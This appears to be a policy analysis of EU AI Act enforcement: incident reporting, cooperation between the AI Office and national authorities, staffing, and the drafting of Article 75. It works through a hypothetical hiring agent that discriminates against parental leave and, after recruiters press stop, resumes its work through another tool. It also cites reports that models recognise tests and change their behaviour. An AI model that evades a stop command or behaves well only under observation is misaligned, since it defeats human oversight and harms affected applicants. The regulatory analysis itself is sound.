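**Incident reports.** When a provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office, the Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the incident happened elsewhere. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its AI hiring agent fails in Denmark, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but the Act doesn't require it to inform the Danish one.

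**Requests and inspections.** The AI Office must send the same home authority a copy of any request for information, and must inform it before an inspection.

Before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system, the AI Office must tell the authority of each affected market that it intends to do so. The Council's earlier draft required notice only of "the relevant decision", so the final wording gives authorities more chance to comment. But it does not set a waiting period or give them a veto. The final text also drops the earlier draft's requirement that the Commission set a procedure for national authorities to object.

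**Help with investigations.** National authorities must give the AI Office the assistance it needs, including during inspections. The Office may also ask an authority to carry out a whole investigation on its behalf, but the authority can probably decline, because Article 75a(5) uses the word "may". The Office can also appoint an authority's experts to its own team if the authority consents.

If an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national authority must assist the AI Office. This would apply if a city council used the AI developer's hiring assistant and the Office needed logs from the council's computers. Under this rule, the council doesn't have to deal with EU officials alone, but the Office needs the national authority's help to see that evidence.

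### A hiring agent that ignores the stop command

Suppose a Danish start-up launches a hiring agent in January 2028, after the human oversight duties have begun to apply. The agent runs on a systemic-risk model from an American developer. On Monday 4 September 2028, recruiters at a Danish supermarket chain, a Portuguese hotel group and a Slovenian public hospital notice that the agent is marking applicants down for taking parental leave. They press the stop button, but the agent resumes the job through another tool and sends several hundred more rejections. All three employers tell the start-up the same day.

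| Date | What happens or falls due | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2028 | Start-up's incident report | Article 73(3) |
| 13 September | First measures by the three authorities, if the report arrived on 6 September | Article 73(8) |
| 26 September | Danish authority asks the AI Office for information about the model | Article 75(3) |
| 26 October | AI Office's answer | Article 75(3) |
| 13 November | Danish authority finds a breach and orders a correction | Article 79(2) |
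| 4 December | Start-up's correction, at the latest | Article 79(2) |
| 6 December | Danish authority restricts the agent and notifies the Commission and other member states | Article 79(5) |
| 6 March 2029 | Objections to the Danish restriction | Articles 79(8) and 81 |
| 6 June 2029 | Commission's decision, if anyone has objected | Article 81 |

#### Who opens the file

The start-up must report the incident to three authorities, because Article 73 requires a report to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. The Act does not appoint a lead authority. The Danish authority is the natural choice to lead because the start-up is based in Denmark, but the other two do not have to wait for it.

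A report is usually due within 15 days, which would be 19 September, but a "widespread infringement" must be reported within two. Under Article 3, this includes the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once, and the agent's treatment of parental leave probably qualifies. The start-up can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

The three authorities must immediately notify the Commission and inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. They must also take appropriate measures within seven days. Nobody knows yet why the agent kept going, so a sensible measure would be to make the start-up cut off the agent's access to email and calendars until the authorities know more.

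#### Who holds the evidence

The employers can show what the recruiters did and when. The start-up has the agent's code, its technical documentation and the instructions it gave the model. The developer has the model and the full results of its tests. If the developer follows the Code of Practice, the AI Office has the developer's report on those tests.

The logs show that the stop command reached the model, which then called the other tool. This suggests that the model is at fault. But the start-up had instructed the model to keep working until it had filled every vacancy, so the fault could lie in how those instructions conflicted with the stop command. The Danish authority wants to know whether the model has resumed tasks in the developer's tests. The start-up asks the developer, which sends a two-page summary and refuses to share more.

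On 26 September, the Danish authority uses Article 75(3) to ask the AI Office for the test results and Article 88(2) to ask the Commission to evaluate the model. The AI Office must answer the first request by 26 October, but the second has no deadline. If the Office does not have the results, it must ask the developer for them, and much of the 30 days may pass before the developer replies.

#### How the Danish authority acts

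In the tests, the model occasionally resumed a task after an order to stop. The Danish authority does not need to settle how much this contributed, because Article 14 required the start-up to design an agent that people can stop, whatever model it chose. The start-up could have met that duty by placing the stop button outside the model, so that pressing it revoked the agent's access to every tool.

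Under the general market surveillance law, the authority must normally give the start-up at least ten working days to comment before ordering a correction. It invites comments after receiving the AI Office's answer, and issues its order on 13 November. The start-up then has at most 15 working days to comply. Article 79(4) requires a company to correct the system everywhere it has sold it in the EU, so complying with the Danish order would give Portuguese and Slovenian recruiters a working stop button too. The case against the start-up may then end there.

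#### What happens if the authorities disagree

If the start-up does not comply, the Danish authority must restrict the agent on the Danish market and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object. If nobody does, the restriction counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures on their own markets.

Suppose the Portuguese authority objects in February because it thinks the model was at fault and the start-up did all it could. This starts the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission consults the Danish authority and the start-up, and must decide within six months of the original notification, even if the objection came late. If the Commission sides with Denmark, all member states must restrict the agent. If it sides with Portugal, Denmark must lift its restriction. If it finds that the agent failed because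 a harmonised standard was deficient, it must start a separate procedure to deal with the standard.

Article 81, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, allows objections only to measures an authority has taken, so Denmark could not use it to challenge Portugal for doing nothing. Denmark would itself have to restrict the agent and wait for the result to bind the other states. The procedure also does not cover a dispute between the Danish authority and the AI Office about whether the model is safe.

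The Commission's position is awkward because it supervises the model and also decides whether the measure against the agent is justified. If the Commission accepted Portugal's argument, it would be saying that a model it supervises had caused discrimination in three countries, so it might find it easier to blame the start-up. An independent body would not have this problem, but the start-up and Denmark can at least challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

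In this example, the Commission decides nine months after the agent ignored the stop command. If the authorities take emergency measures in the first week, these can protect applicants while the dispute continues. The delay is a bigger problem for the start-up, which may lose its customers long before it learns whether Denmark was right.

### If the model developer also made the agent

If the American developer made the hiring agent itself and sold it to the same employers, the AI Office would supervise the agent's design, and the three national authorities would supervise only the employers.

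The developer would still report the incident to the AI Office by 6 September, and the Office would have to take its first measures within seven days of receiving the report. The Office would forward the relevant information to Ireland if the developer's representative were there. The employers, rather than the Office, would probably inform the authorities in Denmark, Portugal and Slovenia, since Article 26 requires deployers to inform the relevant authorities of serious incidents.

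The AI Office could collect evidence much more easily, because it could examine the model, the agent and the instructions that connect them without an Article 75(3) request. It could also order the developer to keep the data. In the start-up's case, the developer might update its model in October, and the version that ignored the stop command could disappear. Article 73(6) forbids the system's provider from altering the system during its own investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. But that rule binds the start-up but not the model developer, and Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to make a model developer preserve evidence.

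If the Danish authority thought that the AI Office was moving too slowly, it could send a formal request under Article 75(2a). If it did so on 26 September 2028, the AI Office would have to answer by 26 January 2029. That is three months longer than the AI Office would have had to supply information about the start-up's model, and it could answer that it did not intend to act. The Danish authority could not restrict the agent itself, but it could check whether the supermarket chain had met its own duties, including the duty to suspend use of a system that may present a risk. This would stop use by only one employer at a time, which would be less effective than fixing the agent.

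The AI Office would need the Slovenian authority's help to see the hospital's logs. If it then decided on a recall, it would notify the authority of each market affected, but those authorities would gain little from the safeguard procedure in Article 81. The article refers to objections to a measure taken by a market surveillance authority, which is the AI Office's role for these systems. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission would be reviewing its own decision. A member state that disagreed would have to go to the EU courts.

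The change therefore simplifies the investigation and removes the risk of three conflicting decisions about the agent. It also removes some deadlines. Under Article 79, a national authority can give a company at most 15 working days to correct a system, while Article 75c requires the AI Office to set a "reasonable period".

### Where a case can stall

#### The AI Office decides what is relevant

Under Article 75(3), the AI Office supplies the information it "considers to be relevant". It might send the Danish authority the developer's conclusion that the model obeys orders to stop, but leave out the tests in which the model disobeyed. The authority may never learn that those tests exist, and the Act gives it no way to appeal the Office's decision about what to send.

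The main safeguard is that the authority may be able to decide without the missing information. Article 21 requires the provider of a high-risk system to show, on request, that the system complies. If the start-up cannot show that people can stop its agent, the authority can find a breach whatever the developer's tests show. This protects applicants, but it is hard on a start-up whose supplier refuses to share information. A precise request also helps, because the AI Office could answer a general question about safety with a summary but would find it harder to call the results of a particular shutdown test irrelevant.

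#### Confidentiality

The AI Office can share the developer's complete test results with the Danish authority, provided that the authority keeps them confidential. Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. It also allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data, and the developer could argue that the Danish authority does not need the complete results. But under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the exchange of information between authorities.

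Using them is a harder problem for the Danish authority. The start-up has a right to answer the evidence against it, but the developer may sell a rival hiring agent and not want the start-up to see how its model behaves in tests. In cases the AI Office runs against a system's provider, Article 75d allows "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties agree on who may see what and the Office decides if they cannot agree. The Act has no equivalent for national cases, so the solution depends on Danish law. The authority could avoid the problem by relying on the employers' logs, which already show that the stop button failed.

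Further limits apply when the deployer is a police, border, immigration or asylum authority. The information that authorities exchange does not include sensitive operational data about the deployer's activities. If the deployer builds its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only staff with the right security clearance may see it. An investigation into an AI agent used by police that ignored a stop command could therefore take much longer than one into a hiring agent.

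#### Nobody knows the cause

The developer may blame the start-up's instructions while the start-up blames the model, and each authority could then wait for the other to establish the cause. The AI Office has another reason to wait. It needs a serious concern about systemic risk before it can request safeguards for the model, and one hiring agent in three countries may not raise such a concern.

The law covers the agent well, because the national authority's duties to act under Articles 79 and 82 do not depend on which component failed. The Commission has no similar duty to act on the model. The start-up can add to the pressure on the Commission by filing its own complaint about the developer under Article 89, and the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert.

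#### Neither authority can fix everything

The Danish authority can make the start-up add a better stop button, and the AI Office can ask the developer to change the model, but neither authority can order the other company to make changes. If both companies are at fault, fixing the problem may take two decisions from two authorities on different timetables.

When a case needs both authorities, the law relies mainly on Article 88(2) and joint investigations, both of which depend on the AI Office's willingness to take part. They matter most when many companies use the same model. Suppose 40 other firms have built agents on the same model as the start-up, and half of them also rely on the model to obey the stop command. Orders against the start-up alone would leave the other firms' customers exposed. National authorities could pursue those firms one by one, but a change to the model, which only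 the AI Office can ask for, might protect all of their customers at once.

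## Do the authorities have the staff and tools to test control?

The AI Office has enough specialists to examine a few models closely, but too few to check every developer's claims about control. National authorities can use more ordinary skills to check whether a recruiter can stop an AI hiring assistant. By June 2026, however, only nine member states had named both of the authorities that the AI Act requires.

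### What a test of control involves

To test whether the model behind a hiring agent resumes its work after an order to stop, the AI Office's staff could build a simulated office with an email account, a calendar and a few hundred invented job applications, let the model start work and order it to stop halfway through. They would have to repeat the test with different tools and instructions, since a model that obeys in one setting may ignore the order in another.

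Rare failures take many trials to find. If a model ignored one stop order in 1,000, a tester who gave 100 orders would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need to give about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Each trial uses computing power, and using too little can make a model look less capable than it is. Gardhouse and colleagues cite March 2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger budget.

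Test results also depend on how much access testers have to the model. Article 92 lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Testers using an ordinary interface see only how the model responds, while deeper access may let them study its internal workings or try a version without its usual safeguards. But deeper access creates security risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that relying on commercial cloud providers for such tests could be a problem.

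Someone then has to interpret the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models can detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their behaviour. It also notes that a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even if a model stops all 3,000 times in a test, a specialist still has to judge whether it obeys orders or has recognised that the office is simulated.

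Testing the hiring assistant itself can be much simpler. An inspector with a test account could submit invented applications, press the stop button and look for emails still waiting to go out. The logs should show what the assistant had finished and what someone needs to reverse. To test the recruiters who oversee the assistant, the inspector could give them 50 scored applications, ten with obvious errors, and count how many they catch. Interviews could then establish whether the recruiters had been trained and whether their managers gave them time to disagree with a score.

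| | Testing a model for loss of control | Testing a hiring assistant for human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, sometimes including its internal workings | A test account, logs, documentation and the workplace |
| Computing power | Possibly thousands of long trials | Usually little |
| Specialists | Machine learning researchers and security engineers | Software testers and people who know recruitment |
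| Main difficulty | The model may behave differently during a test | Recruiters may behave differently when an inspector is watching |

Both tests require people who can build a realistic scenario, read logs and look for ways around a restriction. The overlap grows when the hiring assistant is an agent. If it restarts a job through another tool, the inspector must work out whether the model or the surrounding software caused it. A national authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, but it needs someone who can understand the answer. The AI Office will need people who can test a workplace, because from December 2027 it must enforce the human oversight duties for hiring assistants that model developers themselves sell.

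### The AI Office's resources

#### Staff

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In early 2024, the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from its other departments, and had set aside no extra money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Euronews (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a news article from September 2025, reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160 if nobody had left. But Gardhouse and colleagues give a figure of 125 for late 2025, against a goal of 140.

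The Office had passed that goal by about June 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts are similar. Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit at the end of July. A late-September *New York Times* article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40. The difference may come from vacancies or from who counts as staff, but it is small compared with the staff numbers outside experts have asked for.

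The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Office has 140 staff, but it is more than 60 short of the 200 because some of its six units mainly do other work, such as promoting robotics research or AI for social purposes.

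Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the Office with METR, a private organisation that tests whether AI agents could become dangerous. METR employed 30 people for this narrower task. The comparison shows how much work good testing takes, but METR invents many of its methods, while the Office can use methods that others have developed. The Office can also start from the developers' own reports and repeat only the tests that look doubtful. But unlike METR, it has to enforce a law, so its specialists also have to assess incident reports, question companies and defend their findings in court.

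#### Pay

The Office has trouble competing for technical specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues compared annual base pay for senior technical roles, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

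No regulator is likely to match the salaries in the last row, but the AI Office's gap with the British institute is harder to excuse, since both are public bodies that need the same people. The difference in take-home pay is smaller than the difference shown in the table, because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and many receive an allowance for working abroad. The Office pays policy staff more than the British institute does, and the two pay lawyers similar salaries. The Office's pay disadvantage is therefore greatest for the specialists who would test models.

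Money is only one reason the Office has struggled to fill posts. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities. In September 2025, Transformer listed the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser among the posts that were hard to fill. The adviser is responsible for the scientific quality of the Office's work on models, so a long vacancy could weaken the tests even if the unit had enough junior staff.

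Some strong candidates have come anyway. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. The Office can offer recruits legal powers that the British institute lacks. Rost notes that the institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release, whereas the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access.

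#### Computing power and outside help

Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would obtain computing power, while the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. The EU co-owns several supercomputers, but the AI Act reserves no time on them for the Office.

How much hardware the Office needs depends on the test. If the Office uses a developer's programming interface, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the Office needs little hardware of its own. But the developer may then be able to see the test and recognise who is running it, which is a problem if the Office wants to check whether the model behaves well when nobody expects an inspection. To test a copy of a model independently, the Office would need its own secure and powerful computers.

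The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and one part of the tender covered loss of control. Contractors can supply skills that the Office cannot hire at its own pay rates. But the best evaluators often work for the developers too, so the Commission has to check for conflicts of interest. It also needs enough in-house expertise to notice when a contractor has designed a poor test.

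ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose abilities had prompted questions about whether the EU could enforce its rules. ENISA could help test whether a model can break out of a restricted environment, though this is only one part of assessing loss of control.

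The Office's workload is growing. Under the 2026 amendment, it may run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. The preamble adopted by the European Parliament and Council also makes the Commission responsible for checking systems before they go on sale if the AI Office supervises them and the Act requires an outside assessment. Unless the Commission recruits more people, the specialists who test models will have to do this work too.

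### National authorities

#### How many member states have one?

Published counts range from three member states in early 2025 to all 27. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, counts eight for March 2026. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives the highest count, reporting that every state notified the Commission of its authorities. Rost and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the AI Act, give further figures.

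| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 27 | Early 2025 | States that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority |
| 13 of 27 | August 2025 deadline | States that had named at least one authority |
| 8 of 27 | March 2026 | Single points of contact on the Commission's list |
| 9 of 27 | June 2026 | States that had named both authorities |
| 27 of 27 | June 2026 | States that had named bodies to protect fundamental rights |
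| About 2,000 | After the August 2025 deadline | Individual authorities that states had notified |

A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale. It does not inspect hiring assistants, so a state without one can still have a working inspector, even though it is missing from the count of nine.

The European Commission's list of national contacts understates how many states have named one. An April 2026 copy of the list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still shows eight contacts, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The entries for Denmark and Finland are blank, although both countries had laws in force that named a contact. The Commission was also still reviewing notifications, so a state with a blank entry may already have sent one.

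The figure of 2,000 probably overstates readiness. The list may include many existing regulators for finance, policing and other sectors, and a notification does not show that an authority has AI specialists or that national law lets it impose fines under the AI Act.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if documents do not show whether a hiring assistant discriminates. They cannot use the AI Act to order the assistant off the market themselves.

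The Future of Life Institute's count, dated 17 June, is the best guide to the legal position, though more states may have acted since. Twelve states had made partial progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither authority. In the earlier example of a hiring agent failing in three countries, Denmark and Slovenia would have had their authorities in place by that date, while Portugal had only announced which body would take the role.

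#### Finland, Germany, Ireland and Spain

| Country | Structure | Legal position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Existing regulators, with the transport and communications agency Traficom as single point of contact | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency as market surveillance and notifying authority | Government bill awaiting approval by both houses of parliament |
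| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a National AI Office due to coordinate them from August 2026 | Rules adopted in 2025 |
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency founded in 2023, alongside sector regulators | Agency established, but implementing law still in draft |

Finland's structure makes good use of sector knowledge. Its Energy Authority knows how power grids operate, and its Medicines Agency is used to dealing with health products. But each regulator may see only a few AI cases a year and struggle to justify hiring a specialist who can test an agent. Ireland has the same problem across 15 bodies, but its National AI Office could employ a few specialists for all of them. This would be especially useful because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

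Spain can build AI expertise in one agency, which would make it easier to develop a standard test of stop buttons and use it on many products. But the agency's staff would have to learn how a hospital or a bank works, or get that knowledge from the sector regulators.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that a German draft law from September 2025 provided for 100 full-time posts. That is more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit, but the German staff would also run a sandbox and a help desk for companies. Many would probably be lawyers or advisers, so we can't tell from the total how many could test an AI system.

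These countries may also make it harder for each other to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that national authorities and the AI Office are looking for the same scarce specialists at the same time.

### Remedies in the law

The AI Act and the general market surveillance law offer several ways to reduce a shortage of staff or equipment.

| Remedy | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
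| Article 70(3) | A duty on member states to give their authorities adequate staff, money and infrastructure | In application since August 2025 |
| Article 64(3) | A provision on the AI Office's resources | Added by the 2026 amendment |
| Union AI testing support structures, Article 84 | Tests and independent technical advice for authorities | None listed on the Commission's market surveillance page in April 2026 |
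| Scientific panel, Articles 68 and 69 | Independent experts who advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities | Operating |
| Shared experts, Article 75a | National experts who join an AI Office investigation if their authority agrees | Available since August 2026 |
| Cost recovery, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 | Repayment of an authority's costs by a company that broke the rules | Depends on national law |

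The duties on resources are hard to enforce because they set no minimum numbers. Article 70(3) requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards, and member states must review the authorities' needs every year. The Commission can take a state to court for neglecting these duties, but such cases often last years. They are also easier to win against a state with no authority than against one that has hired, for example, three specialists and considers that enough.

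The preamble to the 2026 amendment calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", and leaves the amount to the normal EU budget procedure. The Office can cite this wording when requesting money, but the wording does not guarantee any posts.

The testing support structures could help national authorities most. A shared laboratory could build one realistic test for hiring agents and run it for all 27 states, which would cost less than 27 separate laboratories and make the results easier to compare. A small authority would then mainly need people who could choose the right test and understand the report. The Commission has a strong reason to get at least one structure working before December 2027, because the first complaints about ineffective stop buttons could arrive soon afterwards.

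After the scientific panel warned in October about unreported incidents, its leaders discussed cooperation in November with the AI Board and the Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, according to Uuk. The panel can advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models and help with national cases that cross borders. Under the 2026 amendment, any fees member states pay for this advice match what the Commission would pay. The panel's few part-time experts can help an authority design a difficult test but cannot replace its inspectors.

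Authorities could recover the cost of some tests from the firms whose products fail. If a national authority spent €40,000 testing a hiring agent and found that recruiters could not stop it, national law might let the authority reclaim the money from the software firm. But the authority has to pay first, and it recovers nothing if the agent passes. This could discourage a small authority from testing a product unless it expects the product to fail.

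Funding is more dependable under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision. The original AI Act created no such fee for model developers. A similar fee could give the AI Office a steady income for testing, but it would not remove the limits on its salaries.

### How large is the capacity gap?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Office is probably understaffed, and the evidence supports them on the loss-of-control duties. Forty people divided equally among the Code's four main systemic risks would leave ten for loss of control, and those ten would also have to read incident reports and write to companies. Ten good specialists could thoroughly test one or two suspicious models, but not every new version from every leading developer.

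But headcount is a poor measure of competence. Five people who have designed tests for AI agents may find more problems than 50 who have not. The safety unit's strength in cybersecurity suits incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Virkkunen's figures do not show how many of its staff could tell whether a model was behaving well only because it had recognised a test. Raising the total to 100 would not make that any clearer.

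It is too early to measure the gap for human oversight. National authorities have until December 2027 to recruit and train people, and some already know a great deal about the places where companies use AI. A medical device inspector may see at once that a doctor with 30 patients on a night shift cannot review every alert. An expert on language models might miss this, even after confirming that the override button works. The AI Office will have to acquire this kind of knowledge for the systems it supervises.

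Recruitment may be one of the areas where authorities are less well staffed and equipped to test AI. Unlike banking and medical devices, it generally has no default supervisor, so the job could go to a telecoms regulator that has never examined a hiring process. That regulator would need help from labour inspectors or equality bodies as much as from machine learning specialists.

A joint exercise would show more about the authorities' capacity than another staff count. The AI Office and several national authorities could each test the same AI hiring agent, with a hidden fault in its stop function, and compare what they found. Testing laboratories in other fields already check their work this way, and the authorities have a year to try it before they must judge real products.

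## Should one authority enforce all the control duties?

One authority probably shouldn't enforce all the control duties. A single enforcer makes most sense where one company builds both the model and the system, and the AI Office already supervises most of those companies. Supervising every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI is different work, because it requires visits, local languages and knowledge of the sector. The AI Office's lack of independence from the rest of the Commission is a more serious problem than the number of enforcers, and it would matter more if the Office enforced everything.

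### How lawmakers negotiated Article 75

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office a non-exclusive power over same-provider systems. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed giving the Office exclusive competence over these systems and over AI in very large platforms, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026). The only exception would be for regulated products such as medical devices.

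Many governments thought this went too far. Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, drafted a first compromise for discussion on 30 January 2026, covered in Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. The governments' comments on the whole bill ran to 226 pages, and Agence Europe interpreted them in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* as a growing wish to regain control over the bill's most sensitive parts. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) followed on 12 February and added an exception for critical infrastructure. Some governments still wanted more exceptions, although Spain did not object to the AI Office's exclusive competence and Germany supported it for very large platforms.

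The European Parliament and Council then negotiated from different texts. The final column of the table shows what they agreed in May 2026.

| Issue | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive |
| Exceptions for same-provider systems | Regulated products | Regulated products and critical infrastructure | The same two, plus systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems for the administration of justice | Largely the Council's list |
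| Companies treated as one provider | None beyond the provider itself | Same group of undertakings | Same undertaking | Same undertaking |
| Independent deployers | Apparently the AI Office | Apparently the AI Office | National authorities | National authorities |
| If the AI Office does not act | No provision | The home country's authority may act against a platform | No provision | A national authority can request an answer within four months |

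Parliament replaced "exclusively competent" with "have powers to supervise and enforce", wording close to the original Article 75. Its rule for platforms followed the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's home authority can enforce some duties unless the Commission has opened a case. Ireland had asked for the opposite order, with the AI Office acting only if the home authority had not, but neither Parliament's rule nor Ireland's was adopted.

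The four-month procedure was in neither Parliament's nor the Council's negotiating text, and it may have been a concession to national authorities in return for exclusivity. In the written comments that the Council of the EU collected in February, the Netherlands warned that if the AI Office declined a case, national authorities could not step in even if they suspected a breach. Slovakia wanted them to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the Office to ask. Under the final law they can raise concerns and demand an answer, but they still cannot take over the case.

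The negotiating texts also help explain the faulty exception for police and border authorities described earlier. The Council's version covered systems from police, border authorities and "financial institutions subject to requirements regarding their internal governance". The negotiators replaced that description of financial institutions with a reference to Article 74(6), but worded it so that it seems to limit the whole list. This drafting history supports reading the condition as applying only to financial institutions.

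### The case for one enforcer

The European Commission was the main advocate of centralisation. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a December presentation to member states, estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new work and could fill 15 of them with existing staff. It estimated that leaving the work to national authorities would take 117 posts across the EU.

A saving of 64 posts is plausible, because many countries would otherwise need specialists to examine the same few developers. But the figures come from the institution that wanted the powers, and they predate the exceptions that returned some systems to national authorities. Poland and Germany criticised the change, but Poland recognised its technical and organisational advantages, and Germany thought it might relieve national authorities of some work.

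Another advantage of a single enforcer is consistency. Suppose a software firm sells its hiring assistant in ten countries and needs to know whether the stop button must also hold back emails already waiting to go out. A single enforcer would give it one answer. If ten authorities gave different answers, the firm might have to design for the strictest one or sell different versions.

But consistent enforcement may not require a single enforcer. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) urges the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" of sectoral and national laws. That passage came from Parliament, which had also tried to remove the AI Office's exclusivity. Parliament apparently thought authorities could coordinate without one of them having sole responsibility.

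The best argument for centralisation remains that a single authority can examine the model and the software around it together when either may be at fault. Germany wanted a single authority for developers of systemic-risk models, except where their systems were related to regulated products.

The European Parliament and Council both agreed to central supervision where the same provider makes the model and the system. Extending it to start-ups that buy their models from someone else would require the AI Office to supervise every company that builds on a general-purpose model, including thousands of small software firms whose products may never raise a question about the model itself.

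Even the current rule could considerably expand the AI Office's work. The Netherlands expected this because smaller organisations would find it easier to develop their own general-purpose models. Poland feared it because a few model developers could come to dominate the market. Both could be right, because the Office gains work whenever the same company makes both the model and the product, whatever the company's size.

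### The case for national enforcement

#### Deployers and sectors

Human oversight depends partly on what happens where people use the system. To find out why recruiters at a Portuguese supermarket chain never reject the system's scores, an inspector may have to interview them in Portuguese, look at their targets and understand Portuguese employment law. The AI Office could hire people to do this, but it would need similar teams for 27 countries. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it would still need national authorities for coercive measures on their territory.

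The Netherlands argued that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the relevant field and might therefore impose unnecessary burdens. Germany did not want the Office to displace specialist supervisors, especially in finance. The final law only partly meets these objections. For example, when a developer sells banks a credit-scoring system built on its own model, the developer's supervisor may know little about lending, even if it knows a great deal about the model.

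The Office can bring in national experts to fill that gap. This addresses Germany's concern about knowledge better than its concern about authority, because the financial supervisor may advise on the case but does not decide it.

#### Legal limits on central power

Estonia asked why national authorities would not be enough. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves. Estonia therefore wanted to limit the AI Office's competence to cases with a cross-border aspect. This limit would have made little difference to most large developers, which sell throughout the EU, but it would have kept a developer that sells only in Estonia under Estonian supervision.

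Estonia had more success with a second objection. The Commission had planned to define the AI Office's enforcement powers in an implementing act, which it adopts itself. Estonia argued that the EU treaties require lawmakers to settle essential matters, such as investigative powers and penalties, in the law itself. The final amendment sets out the main powers in Articles 75a to 75d.

Other governments worried about EU officials investigating public bodies. Poland warned that access to these bodies' AI systems could expose personal data on millions of people. The Netherlands did not want the AI Office inspecting the premises of its police or courts. It proposed that national authorities keep their powers over AI used in public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections, alongside those of the Office. Lawmakers instead adopted narrower exceptions and gave national authorities a role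 in investigations of public bodies.

Austria also wanted to leave the Act's prohibited practices to national authorities. It argued that market surveillance involves weighing risks, whereas certain fundamental rights deserve protection no matter how unlikely the harm is. This argument did not persuade the other negotiators. It could also apply to national market surveillance authorities, which use the same legal framework.

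#### Several authorities as a safeguard

Rost sees having many authorities as a source of resilience, because others may compensate if one national authority fails. This argument holds reasonably well for a start-up's hiring assistant. If the Danish authority ignores a broken stop button, the Portuguese authority can investigate the same product. The argument is much weaker for an AI developer's own assistant, because no national authority can take action against the developer if the AI Office does nothing. Centralisation prevents authorities from making conflicting decisions about the product, but it also means that no second authority can correct a mistake.

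#### Data protection authorities and civil society

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, asking lawmakers to ensure that the AI Office's role did not overlap with the Supervisor's independent oversight of AI in EU institutions. Parliament wrote that limit into its version of Article 75 and also required the AI Office to coordinate closely with data protection authorities when a case involved personal data.

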